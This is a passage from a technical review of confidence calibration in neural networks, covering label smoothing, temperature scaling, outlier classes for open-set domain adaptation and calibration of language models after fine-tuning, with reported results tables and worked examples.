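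The loss of detail may also harm transfer. Wei and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Simon Kornblith and colleagues in which several alternatives to cross-entropy, including logit normalisation, raised accuracy on ImageNet but made features less useful for other tasks. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) cites the same study for a similar effect of label smoothing. Smoothing removes distinctions within a source class that a new task may need. Domain adaptation usually keeps the same classes, so this harm may not appear there, but these results are a reason to doubt that lowering confidence on the source generally makes features less specific to it.

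### A weaker ranking of errors

Many systems use confidence to decide which predictions to accept and which to pass to a person. Only the ranking matters here, and mistakes should rank below correct answers. Xia and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch, varying only the strength of label smoothing. Smoothing sometimes improved overall accuracy, but it consistently made this ranking worse. When they required an error rate of at most 1% on accepted ImageNet pictures, the smoothed networks could accept almost none.

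This is surprising at first, because smoothing every label by the same formula preserves the order of the true probabilities. A network that fitted the smoothed probabilities perfectly would rank its predictions just as well as before. Xia and colleagues locate the problem in examples that the network fits poorly. Compared with plain cross-entropy, smoothing adds

ε × (probability that the prediction is correct − 1/K)

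to the gradient on the largest logit, and so holds that logit down. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the added gradient is 0.085 for a prediction with a 95% chance of being correct and 0.03 for one with a 40% chance. Smoothing therefore suppresses the good prediction almost three times as strongly. If both start with the same confidence, the mistake can end up ranked higher.

The effect was larger when the data included a change of domain. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and accepted the most confident 10% of predictions:

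| Smoothing strength | Photographs accepted | Wrong (%) | Sketches accepted | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,940 | 1.2 | 1,148 | 6.4 |
| 0.1 | 7,422 | 2.3 | 1,666 | 17.8 |
| 0.2 | 6,808 | 3.3 | 2,280 | 24.1 |
| 0.3 | 6,726 | 3.8 | 2,362 | 27.4 |

Smoothing made sketches more likely to be among the most confident predictions and raised their error rate. A penalty that lowers confidence overall can therefore still leave a network too confident about the unfamiliar domain relative to the familiar one.

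The result seems to conflict with that of Zou and colleagues, whose penalty lowered confidence mainly on mistakes. But Zou and colleagues trained on target pseudo-labels. Many of these were wrong, and without a penalty the network would have learned the errors at full confidence. Xia and colleagues used correct labels and no sketches in training. They also measured the ranking of individual predictions, whereas Zou and colleagues compared averages.

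The damage is partly reversible. At the same confidence, the smoothed networks tended to have a higher largest logit when they were wrong. This difference is lost in the softmax output, which depends only on differences between logits. Xia and colleagues recovered it after training by subtracting the average logit from each logit, dividing by a measure of the logit vector's size, and using the largest result in place of confidence. This greatly improved the ranking of predictions for smoothed networks and made little difference for those trained with plain cross-entropy. The size measure has to be tuned on labelled held-out data.

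Other methods share this problem with label smoothing. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that most methods for improving confidence estimates make it harder to detect misclassified inputs.

### Recalibration after a penalty

Wang and colleagues raise a related objection. They trained networks with plain cross-entropy or a penalty, then applied temperature scaling to each. The figures are ECE in percent, before and after scaling:

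| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 | 1.01 → 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 | 3.00 → 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 | 2.34 → 2.14 |
| News articles (20 Newsgroups) | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 | 3.82 → 3.77 |

Before scaling, both penalties gave much lower errors than cross-entropy. Afterwards, cross-entropy had the lowest error in every row, although its lead over smoothing on CIFAR-100 was negligible. Focal loss also reduced accuracy on the news articles from 72.9% to 59.2%.

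The proposed reason is that penalties compress the logits. Wang and colleagues measured each training image's difficulty by when the network began classifying it correctly for good. Easy and hard images had visibly different logits after ordinary training, but smoothing packed the logits into a much narrower range with little separation. The network's average confidence could then match its accuracy while its confidence in individual predictions remained too high or too low, and no single temperature can correct errors in both directions.

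The comparison has a limitation. Wang and colleagues chose each penalty's strength to minimise ECE on the test data *before* scaling, so a weaker penalty might have done better afterwards. Liu and colleagues provide a partial reply with their thresholded penalty:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Thresholded penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species (CUB-200-2011) | 6.75 → 2.00 | 5.16 → 3.05 | 2.78 → 1.72 |
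| News articles | 22.75 → 3.01 | 8.07 → 3.69 | 5.40 → 2.09 |

Label smoothing again did worse than cross-entropy after scaling, which supports the original objection. The thresholded penalty did better, so training with a penalty doesn't have to make later calibration worse. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues also found that focal loss gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy after scaling (1.34% against 2.34%), the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found.

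A penalty can also be the wrong correction, because some recent image classifiers are already underconfident and penalizing peaked outputs would normally make them more so. Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained with focal loss, had a best temperature of 0.76, which means that its probabilities needed sharpening. The brain-scan networks that Asare trained with label smoothing also needed sharpening. It is worth checking whether confidence exceeds accuracy on held-out data before adding a penalty.

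### When temperature scaling is enough

Temperature scaling is usually the better choice when the only problem is the size of the probabilities, new data resemble the training data, and some labelled examples are available to fit the temperature. It needs no retraining, and Wang and colleagues found that it worked well even with a small held-out set. On their CIFAR-10 network, temperature scaling after ordinary training gave an ECE of 0.95%, compared with 2.72% for label smoothing alone.

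Rescaling a trained network's outputs can't change its features, so a penalty during training is worth testing to weaken a shortcut or prepare the network for adaptation. LogitNorm is also a reasonable option for rejecting unfamiliar inputs, provided the user rescales its probabilities afterwards. For ranking errors by confidence, plain cross-entropy is a safer starting point than label smoothing.

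When the target domain differs from the source and has no labels, a penalty strength chosen on the source is no more reliable than a temperature fitted on the source. Wang and colleagues leave calibration under a change of domain to future work, and Liu and colleagues list it as a limitation of their work.

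## Adding an explicit outlier class

A confidence penalty doesn't change the output classes, so a network with only vehicle classes must still classify a horse as a vehicle. Adding an outlier class lets the network classify the horse as an outlier instead.

### What an extra output changes

Suppose a photograph of a horse produces the logits 1, 0 and 0 for car, bus and truck. The softmax gives "car" a probability of 0.58. Adding a fourth output for outliers, with a logit of 3, lowers the probability of "car" to 0.11. "Bus" and "truck" get 0.04 each, and the outlier class gets 0.81. The known classes keep their proportions, so "car" still has 58% of the probability that remains outside the outlier class.

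If z_o is the outlier logit and S is the sum of the exponentials of the known logits, the outlier class has the probability

p_o = exp(z_o) / (exp(z_o) + S)

and every known class has its old probability multiplied by 1 − p_o. The extra output also makes the overall level of the known logits matter. In an ordinary softmax, adding 5 to all of them changes nothing. With the outlier logit fixed at 3, it lowers p_o from 0.81 to 0.03. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, trace this idea to a 1990 system for reading handwriting, which added a constant to the denominator of the softmax. The constant works like an outlier output that training never updates.

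### Why the output needs examples

Source images alone can't train the extra output to recognise anything. The label for the outlier class is 0 on every source image, so the gradient at its logit is always positive and gradient descent always lowers that logit. For example, if the image with logits 1, 0, 0 and 3 is a car, the gradients are −0.89, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.81.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OneRing*, show the result with four clusters of points in a plane. They trained a classifier with four outputs on three of the clusters, using ordinary cross-entropy. The classifier divided the plane among the three known classes, so it assigned every point in the fourth cluster to one of them.

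The methods for training an outlier class differ mainly in where they get their examples. Some use real images of other things, some use unlabelled target data, and some construct examples from the known classes.

### Training on real outliers

The most direct method is to collect images that belong to none of the known classes and label them all "outlier". Object detectors have long had such a background class. An alternative keeps the original outputs and trains the network to give every known class the same probability on outliers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, use the loss

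cross-entropy on labelled images + β × KL(u‖p) on outliers

The second term is the same divergence from uniform probabilities that label smoothing adds, but it applies only to outliers, so the network can stay confident about ordinary images.

Both approaches depend on the choice of outliers. Lee and colleagues trained one network on house numbers with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, and another with the two datasets swapped. The table gives FPR95, the percentage of outliers wrongly accepted.

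| Known classes | Outliers in the test | Cross-entropy | With the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Small ImageNet photographs, not used in training | 51.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers, used in training | 86.3 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet photographs, not used in training | 86.4 | 90.1 |

The CIFAR-10 network learned to reject house numbers almost perfectly but became slightly worse at rejecting other photographs. House numbers are easy to tell from photographs of animals and vehicles, so the network could learn to reject them without learning much about the boundaries of its known classes.

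Dhamija and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with handwritten digits. Training with letters as outliers also protected the network against CIFAR photographs, but training with CIFAR photographs did not protect it against letters.

Lee and colleagues therefore tried to generate outliers close to the known classes. They trained a generator to make images that resemble the training images but receive uniform probabilities from the classifier. These competing aims favour images at the edge of the training data. For the CIFAR-10 network, the method lowered FPR95 on a set of scene photographs from 86.0% to 60.9%. But they tuned the settings on 1,000 images from each outlier dataset, which nobody would have if the outliers were unknown.

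*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) introduces outlier exposure, a method that trains an already trained classifier for a few more passes with a loss like that of Lee and colleagues. For CIFAR networks, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web, with the images that also appear in CIFAR removed. Hendrycks and colleagues did not tune on the test outliers, and they found that large collections of real images worked better than generated images.

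They define FPR95 the other way round, as the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of outliers. Outlier exposure lowered the average rate across several unfamiliar datasets from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, the rate was 32.3% for a plain classifier, 37.3% with generated outliers and 11.8% after further training on real ones.

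The variety of the outliers mattered more than their quantity. Using 50,000 images from the web collection instead of all of them made almost no difference. When the outliers for a CIFAR-10 network came from CIFAR-100, detection improved markedly as the number of outlier classes rose from 10 to 30, but barely improved beyond 50. Ordinary images with added noise were useless as outliers, because the network memorised the noise pattern and detected nothing else.

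### Outlier class or uniform probabilities

In early comparisons, training classifiers to give outliers uniform probabilities worked better than adding a class for them. Hendrycks and colleagues report that classifiers with a reject class performed worse, even with outlier exposure. Dhamija and colleagues argue that a background class forces the features of all unknown inputs into one region, however different the inputs are. Training for uniform probabilities allows an unknown input to share features with known classes, as long as no class dominates.

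They also tested a version that controls the length of the feature vector just before the logits. It adds a penalty that shrinks this vector towards zero for outliers and keeps it above a minimum length for known classes. In a network without bias terms, a zero vector makes all the logits zero and the probabilities uniform. (LogitNorm produced a similar difference in length without using any outliers.)

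The table shows the percentage of known test images that each network classified correctly when the threshold let through 1% of the unknown ones. The digit network was trained with letters as outliers, and the CIFAR-10 network with half of the CIFAR-100 classes. In the last row, the unknown images come from the other half.

| Known classes | Unknown test images | Cross-entropy | Background class | Uniform probabilities | Uniform, with length control |
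|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Devanagari characters | 7.8 | 75.3 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| Digits | NotMNIST letters | 49.5 | 90.7 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 46.0 | 48.0 | 42.8 | 50.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Other CIFAR-100 classes | 23.4 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 36.0 |

Uniform probabilities did much better than the background class on digits but not on CIFAR-10. The digit network had only two features before its logits, so that the researchers could plot them, and a separate region for everything unknown is hard to fit in two dimensions. The CIFAR-10 network had 1,024 features, and its background class did better on house numbers and about equally well on the unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes.

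Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain why the two approaches often agree. Let q be the true probability that an input is ordinary and not an outlier, given the mixture of the two in training. Let r_k be the true probability of class k if the input is ordinary. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the two losses lead to these probabilities for a known class:

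| Training | Probability of class k |
|---|---|
| Outlier class | q × r_k |
| Uniform probabilities over K classes | q × r_k + (1 − q)/K |

Both methods therefore estimate the same two quantities, but they differ in the score that a user can compare with the threshold. With an outlier class, the score can be either 1 − p_o, which equals q, or the largest probability of any known class, which is q times the largest r_k. With uniform training, the only score available is the model's largest class probability.

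For example, one input to a ten-class network might have q = 0.8 and a largest r_k of 0.5, and a second might have q = 0.5 and a largest r_k of 0.8. The score 1 − p_o is 0.8 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the first looks more ordinary. The largest known-class probability is 0.40 for both. With uniform training, the largest class probability is 0.42 for the first and 0.45 for the second, so the second looks more ordinary.

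Bitterwolf and colleagues trained all the versions with the same architecture and schedule, using a large set of web photographs as outliers. These are their FPR95 figures, in percent, on data that the networks had not seen in training:

| Known classes | Outliers in the test | Cross-entropy | Uniform probabilities | Outlier class, by 1 − p_o | Outlier class, by largest known probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
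| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 47.9 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 60.4 | 54.1 | 72.0 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Average of seven sets | 53.0 | 15.2 | 18.8 | 16.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 75.5 | 47.4 | 11.6 | 37.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.6 | 84.6 | 93.9 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Average of six sets | 67.6 | 35.0 | 31.1 | 33.3 |

Over five combinations of datasets, the averages were 19.5% for uniform probabilities, 19.3% for the outlier class judged by 1 − p_o, and 19.6% for the outlier class judged by the largest known-class probability, compared with 60.8% for a plain classifier. Training on outliers mattered far more than how the network used them. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the largest known-class probability for unfamiliar situations, because it also reflects the classifier's uncertainty and depends less on the particular outliers in training.

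The two methods still differ on inputs far from all the training data, where Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network becomes almost certain of some class. Training for uniform probabilities doesn't prevent this unless the training outliers cover the distant region, but if the network has an outlier class, that can be the class it becomes certain of. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, using two clusters in a plane with training outliers close around them. The network trained for uniform probabilities was highly confident about many distant points, while the network with an outlier class rejected them. Both methods worked when the training outliers covered the whole test area. Vernekar and colleagues don't guarantee that a network will always choose the outlier class far from the data, and they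 found that a generator like Lee and colleagues' failed to surround the clusters with outliers even in two dimensions.

### When the known classes change domain

All of these experiments took their known test images from the same source as the training images. In domain adaptation the known classes look different too, and the formula for the outlier class then has an unwelcome consequence. The probability that an input is ordinary is

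q = a × P(x | source) / (a × P(x | source) + (1 − a) × P(x | outliers))

where a is the share of ordinary images in training. Suppose that the source consists of renderings of vehicles and the outliers are photographs of animals and furniture. A photograph of a truck has practically no chance of occurring among the renderings. If it has even a small chance of occurring among the outliers, q is close to zero, and an ideally trained outlier class rejects it.

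A real network might still recognise the truck by its shape, because it has to generalise from a finite sample. But the training lets it detect outliers easily by checking whether the image is a photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar problem with text. When the outlier sentences differed superficially from ordinary ones, the network could find easy cues, and detection improved significantly once the researchers made the two sets more alike. An outlier class can therefore increase a network's dependence on features of the source domain. To avoid this, the outliers should look like the source in everything except their class, or the training should include images from the target.

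### Learning from unlabelled target data

Saito and colleagues took their examples of unknown classes from the target domain, where they occur unlabelled among the known ones. Their network has K + 1 outputs and two parts, one that computes features and a classifier on top. Both parts learn to classify the source images correctly. On target images, they use the loss

L = −t log p_o − (1 − t) log(1 − p_o), with t = 0.5

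The classifier is trained to lower this loss and the feature layers to raise it. The derivative of L with respect to the outlier logit is p_o − t, so the classifier moves p_o towards t = 0.5, while the feature layers move it further from 0.5. For example, the feature layers change the features of an image with p_o = 0.6 to make the outlier class more probable, and make those of an image with p_o = 0.4 more like the source features.

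The network can reject images only because t is less than 1. With t = 1, the feature layers could raise the loss only by lowering p_o, so training would push them to match every target image to the source. This is ordinary feature alignment, which risks negative transfer when the target contains unknown classes.

On VisDA, with six vehicle classes known, Saito and colleagues compared their method with an open-set support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that rejects inputs whose score is low for every known class. The figures are accuracies in percent:

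| Method | Car | Truck | Mean of six known classes | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on source-trained features | 66.5 | 20.8 | 54.9 | 38.0 |
| SVM after aligning the domains | 71.7 | 22.3 | 57.8 | 41.9 |
| Outlier class | 49.1 | 29.4 | 61.1 | 89.7 |

The outlier class more than doubled the share of unknown images that the network rejected and raised average accuracy on vehicles, though cars were the main exception. The trade-off between classifying known images and rejecting unknown ones was clearer when the researchers adapted from house numbers to handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as the known classes. Aligning the domains gave 75.3% accuracy on the known digits but rejected only 0.7% of the unknown ones. Using the outlier class gave 59.1% accuracy on the known digits and rejected 82.3% of the unknown ones.

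The method depends on its initial prediction for each image, much as entropy minimisation does. If the domain change makes a real truck look unfamiliar, p_o can begin above 0.5, and the feature layers then push the truck further towards rejection. Accuracy also fell as the researchers increased the share of unknown images in the target.

### Using only the known classes

Yang and colleagues train an outlier class without any outliers. They assume that the class most similar to any known class could be one the network has never seen, and so they train the outlier output to come second on every source image. The loss has two parts:

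1. ordinary cross-entropy over all K + 1 outputs, with the true class as the label
2. cross-entropy over the K outputs that remain after removing the true class, with "outlier" as the label

The first part of the loss keeps the outlier logit below that of the right class, and the second raises it above those of the wrong classes. Suppose training has produced the logits 6, 0, 0 and 3 for a typical car, 0, 6, 0 and 3 for a bus, and 0, 0, 6 and 3 for a truck, with the outlier class last. If the logits are linear in the features, an unfamiliar object whose features are an equal mix of all three has the logits 2, 2, 2 and 3. The outlier class then has the highest logit, although it came second on every training image. On the four clusters in the plane, this loss produced a fourth region that covered the unseen cluster.

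By the same arithmetic, the method should fail when an unknown object resembles one known class. A horse with a rider, for example, may resemble a motorcycle. Such an object gets logits close to 6, 0, 0 and 3, and the network accepts it. Like ordinary cross-entropy, the loss doesn't limit confidence.

After training on the source, Yang and colleagues adapt the network to the target by minimising entropy. They give the images predicted as known and those predicted as unknown equal total weight, however many there are of each. In one Office-Home task, adapting from photographs to clip art, unweighted entropy minimisation gave 19.2% accuracy on known classes and 97.8% on unknown ones, so the network was assigning most target images to the outlier class. With the weights, the accuracies were 57.8% and 71.6%. An outlier class can dominate the predictions in the same way as a known class, and a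 similar reweighting helps.

The results vary with the size of the domain change. Yang and colleagues report the harmonic mean of accuracy on known and unknown classes. On Office-Home, adaptation raised it from 67.7% to 71.8%, equal to the best earlier method, which needs the source data during adaptation. On VisDA, adaptation raised it from 35.2% to 60.7%, compared with 53.1% for that method. An outlier class trained only on renderings therefore detected unknown photographs poorly until the network had adapted to photographs.

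The second part of the loss can also interfere with the first. On DomainNet, which had 200 source classes in this test, the network had trouble fitting even its labelled training images. The researchers had to train it with ordinary cross-entropy first and add the second part later, in most cases at a fifth of its usual strength.

### Building outliers by splicing features

Kundu, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Inheritable Models for Open-Set Domain Adaptation*, also start from known classes, but they construct explicit outliers. In the practical setting they consider, a company trains a model on private data and passes it to a client, who must adapt it without seeing those data. The company therefore has to build the ability to reject unknown classes into the model beforehand. Kundu and colleagues argue that adaptation tends to align unknown images with known classes because the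 model is overconfident.

Training on the source has two stages. In the first, the network learns the known classes with ordinary cross-entropy. The researchers then freeze its main part, an image network that produces 2,048 features in most of the experiments, and build outliers from those features in three steps:

1. Take two source images from different classes, such as a car and a bus.
2. Find the largest 15% of the car's features, about 307 of them.
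3. Replace these with the values that the bus has at the same positions.

With six features and the largest third replaced, the result might look like this:

| | Features |
|---|---|
| Car | 9, 1, 7, 0, 2, 1 |
| Bus | 1, 8, 2, 6, 0, 3 |
| Spliced | 1, 1, 2, 0, 2, 1 |
| Halfway between car and bus | 5, 4.5, 4.5, 3, 1, 2 |

The strongest features in the late layers of an image network tend to respond to parts of particular objects. The spliced example loses the car's strong features without gaining the bus's, because the bus's features are usually weak where the car's are strong. The halfway example keeps much of both sets of strong features.

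The researchers make 20,000 spliced examples for Office-31 and 50,000 for each of the larger datasets. They group these with k-means clustering, which assigns each example to the group with the nearest average, and treat each group as a separate negative class. They use four times as many negative classes as known ones, so Office-31, with ten known classes, gets 40. In the second stage of training, they train the layers above the frozen part on both the source images and the spliced examples, with one softmax over all the classes (50 for Office-31).

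Splicing partly avoids the problem with using photographs as outliers. A spliced example keeps 85% of a source image's features, so traits common to the source domain, such as the look of a rendering, should often appear in both known and negative examples. Kundu and colleagues did not test this directly.

### Weighting the target images

The client receives the trained model and a set of unlabelled target images. Each image has a weight w, the largest probability the original model gives to any known class. The softmax includes the negative classes, so w is low when those classes receive much of the probability. The client then trains new feature layers using a loss with three terms. These layers start as a copy of the old ones, and the classifier stays fixed.

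The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, applied only to the 15% of target images with the highest weights, with the model's own predictions as pseudo-labels. In the task where the researchers checked these labels, nearly all were correct.

The second term applies to all target images and separates known from unknown:

−w log s − (1 − w) log(1 − s)

Here s is the total probability of the known classes. For a given image, this term is lowest when s = w. An image with a weight of 0.9 moves towards the known classes and one with a weight of 0.1 towards the negative classes, but the term has no reason to push either to complete certainty. It therefore limits confidence in much the same way as a smoothed label. (In practice, the researchers divide the weights in each batch by the largest one, so at least one image per batch has a target of 1.)

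The third term is w times the entropy among the known classes plus (1 − w) times the entropy among the negative classes. It makes the model more certain about which known class a familiar image belongs to, without requiring the same certainty for an unfamiliar image. At the end, the model labels an image "unknown" if the most probable class is a negative one.

### How large the gain was

Kundu and colleagues compared their method with STA, the best earlier one, which trains on source and target images together. The score is the average accuracy over the known classes and one combined unknown class, in percent:

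| Dataset | No adaptation | STA, with source data | Splicing, without source data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 84.2 | 92.9 | 93.4 |
| Office-Home | 65.3 | 69.5 | 69.6 |
| VisDA | not given | 66.8 | 68.1 |

The margins on the first two datasets are very small. On Office-31, results varied between runs by up to 1.3 points (one standard deviation) on individual tasks. Splicing did better than STA on four of the six tasks, worse on one and equally well on the other. On Office-Home, it did better on seven of 12 tasks and worse on four. These figures show that a model can do about as well as STA without any source data during adaptation, which was the purpose of the method, but they don't establish that splicing is more accurate. When two clients adapted the same model, splicing took 435 seconds in total, against 1,150 for STA.

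The score depends little on how well a model handles unknown classes. With ten known classes, the unknown class counts for one eleventh, so a model with 95% accuracy on known classes would score 86% even if it never rejected anything. For this reason, Yang and colleagues prefer the harmonic mean. The published averages imply an unknown accuracy on Office-31 of roughly 82% for splicing and 81% for STA, a difference within the rounding error. On VisDA, they imply about 88% for splicing and 84% for STA.

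In the supplementary material, Kundu and colleagues compare three ways of making the negative examples on Office-31. One, interpolation, mixes the features of two classes in random proportions. Another, suppression, multiplies the largest 15% of a single image's features by a random number between 0.2 and 0.3.

| Negative examples | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Interpolation | 86.3 |
| Suppression | 93.1 |
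| Splicing | 93.4 |

Interpolation scored only two points higher than no adaptation. The researchers attribute this to mixtures lying only between the known classes, while real unknown inputs can lie elsewhere. Suppression and splicing scored nearly the same, which suggests that the benefit comes from removing the strongest features and that the second class contributes little. Splicing is easier to use because it doesn't require a search for a suitable range of multipliers.

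### One outlier class or several

Geometry gives a reason to use several outlier outputs. The logits are linear functions of the last layer's features, so if the outlier logit exceeds every known logit at two points, it also exceeds them at every point on the line segment between them. A single outlier class therefore occupies a convex region. If unknown inputs lie on both sides of the known classes, one output can't cover both sides without also covering the known classes in the middle, but two outputs can cover one side each.

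The argument applies only to the last layer. Earlier layers can transform the features so that all the outliers lie on one side, as they evidently did in the experiment by Vernekar and colleagues, where a single outlier class surrounded two clusters. The results of Dhamija and colleagues also fit this explanation, since the background class was most clearly at a disadvantage in the network with only two features. A large network should have less need for extra outputs.

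The available evidence doesn't show a strong effect of the number of negative classes. Kundu and colleagues varied this number and the share of features they replaced, and found that performance changed little over the range they tried. Their spliced examples pass through several trainable layers before the classifier, so this result would be expected if those layers provide the nonlinearity.

Using several outlier outputs also complicates the decision to reject an image. Forty outlier outputs with logits of 0 together receive as much probability as one with a logit of log 40, about 3.7. Suppose that each of the 40 has a probability of 0.015 and the most probable known class has 0.3. The outlier probabilities total 0.6, but a rule that picks the largest single output would still accept the image as known. Summing the outlier probabilities before comparing would reject it. Kundu and colleagues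 use the sum, as 1 − s, during adaptation, but use the largest single output to choose the final label.

### Unknown classes close to known ones

Bitterwolf and colleagues found that training with web photographs as outliers helped their networks reject house numbers, but hardly helped them reject objects similar to the known classes. When the known classes came from CIFAR-10, which contains trucks, the test images from CIFAR-100 included pickup trucks. The network with an outlier class wrongly accepted more of these CIFAR-100 images than a plain classifier did when scored by 1 − p_o. Every method that used outliers also did worse than the plain classifier on CIFAR-10 images when CIFAR-100 supplied the known classes.

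The network probably learns an outlier class that separates the known images from the training outliers but leaves similar objects from another dataset on the known side. In that case p_o is near zero for all of these objects and can't distinguish them from known images, while the probabilities of the known classes may still reflect some uncertainty. This would explain why the largest known probability did better than 1 − p_o on these images for both networks.

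Saito and colleagues saw a related failure without any change of domain. They trained on house numbers, with 0 to 4 as known classes and unlabelled images of all ten digits. The outlier class caught only 19.2% of the unknown digits, while an open-set SVM on the same features caught 93.1%. The features therefore did separate the two groups and the fault lay in the classifier's boundary, which shows that a network can learn the distinction and still reject few unknowns.

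### Accuracy on known classes

Training on outliers needn't make a network worse at its original task. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 both with and without an outlier class. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 77.6% with the class and 77.2% without it. They suggest that the outliers help the network learn better features. A version that trained an ordinary classifier and a separate outlier detector on shared features gives some support for this. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's own confidence became much better at rejecting outliers, with FPR95 falling from 53.0% to 29.3%, although its loss function had not changed. On CIFAR-100 there was no such improvement.

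Adding an outlier class can reduce accuracy on known classes when the domain changes. Saito and colleagues' method was 17 points less accurate on cars than the SVM on source-trained features, and its mistakes included rejecting vehicles because other objects surrounded or partly hid them. Such errors are hard to avoid with unlabelled target data, because the network can have trouble distinguishing an unusual view of a known class from a typical view of an unknown one.

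### An overconfident outlier class

Cross-entropy training keeps increasing the network's confidence in the outlier class, as it does for any other class. The adversarial loss of Saito and colleagues adds to this because its gradient for the feature layers approaches 0.5 rather than 0 as p_o approaches 0 or 1. A network with an outlier class can therefore be almost certain that a real truck is not a vehicle.

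Label shift can make p_o too high even when the outlier class is perfectly trained, because outliers may be more common in training than in use. Suppose training gives ordinary images and outliers equal weight, but only one input in ten is an outlier when people use the network. In training, an input with p_o = 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 of being an outlier. In use, the odds are 9 × (0.1/0.9), or 1 to 1, so the correct probability is 0.5. If p_o is 0.5, the correct probability is 0.1.

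Shifting the outlier logit alone, in this case by log(1/9), or about −2.2, corrects this. Temperature scaling can't, because it never changes which output is largest. Calculating the shift requires an estimate of how common unknown classes are in the target, which is hard to get without labels. The correction also assumes that the unknown inputs resemble the outliers used in training.

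## The same loss in language models

At each position in a text, a language model predicts a token from its vocabulary. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) describes fine-tuning as classification with one class for each token in the vocabulary. For Google's Gemma 2 models, that is about 256,000 classes. The loss and its gradient have the same form as in image classification.

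The main difference is the data. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model processes most of its text only once, so the training loss stays close to the loss on unseen text. Confident mistakes raise this loss, so gradient descent tends to keep the logits from growing too large. Similar phrases also continue in different ways across varied text, so the loss is lowest at finite logits, as it is for images whose labels vary.

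Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller dataset, such as a few thousand questions with answers, often for several passes. From the second pass on, the model has already trained on every answer, and most questions have only one. It can then lower its training loss by becoming more certain, as the image classifiers did once they had memorised CIFAR-100.

### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

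The probability of a single token is easy to read off, but the same answer can be worded in many ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues therefore drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

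Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. Many of the instruction-tuned versions, which developers had trained further to follow requests, were miscalibrated and usually overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the good calibration by extending the work of Błasiok and colleagues to whole answers. If a model is right less often than its confidence implies, making every wording of its most likely answer slightly less probable would lower the expected loss, and pretraining should make such an easy improvement. But the network can do this only if it can predict, before the first token, how its answers will be distributed. It usually can't when it works through a mathematics problem step by step, and the pretrained models were indeed miscalibrated in that case, though they were underconfident. On grade-school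 problems, the most common answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of the sampled answers.

Some kinds of later training seem to harm calibration more than others. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and a version fine-tuned with cross-entropy were both better calibrated than a third, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation. That method trains a model to favour the better of two responses, and its loss is not a proper scoring rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which show a similar pattern. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and calibration was worse after reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that the models that score responses during reinforcement learning often favour confident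 ones, correct or not, according to earlier work described in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026).

Fine-tuning with cross-entropy can also cause overconfidence. Huang and colleagues found this in several families of models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The calibration result of Nakkiran and colleagues applies to data like the training data and assumes a nearly optimal expected loss, so it doesn't guarantee calibration when a model is fitted to a small set of instructions and then is tested on exam questions. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports worse calibration after instruction tuning in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data.

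Later training doesn't always leave a model overconfident. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked models that process images and text to state their confidence in words. On a test of image understanding, the ECE was 32.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 but 4.7% for its reasoning model o3. However, stated confidence differs from token probability, and a model can be well calibrated on one but not the other.

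### More training, fewer solved problems

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, show what repeated passes can do when a user may sample many answers. This is common in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a set of tests can pick out a correct answer. If a model gives the correct answer to one problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent samples is correct is

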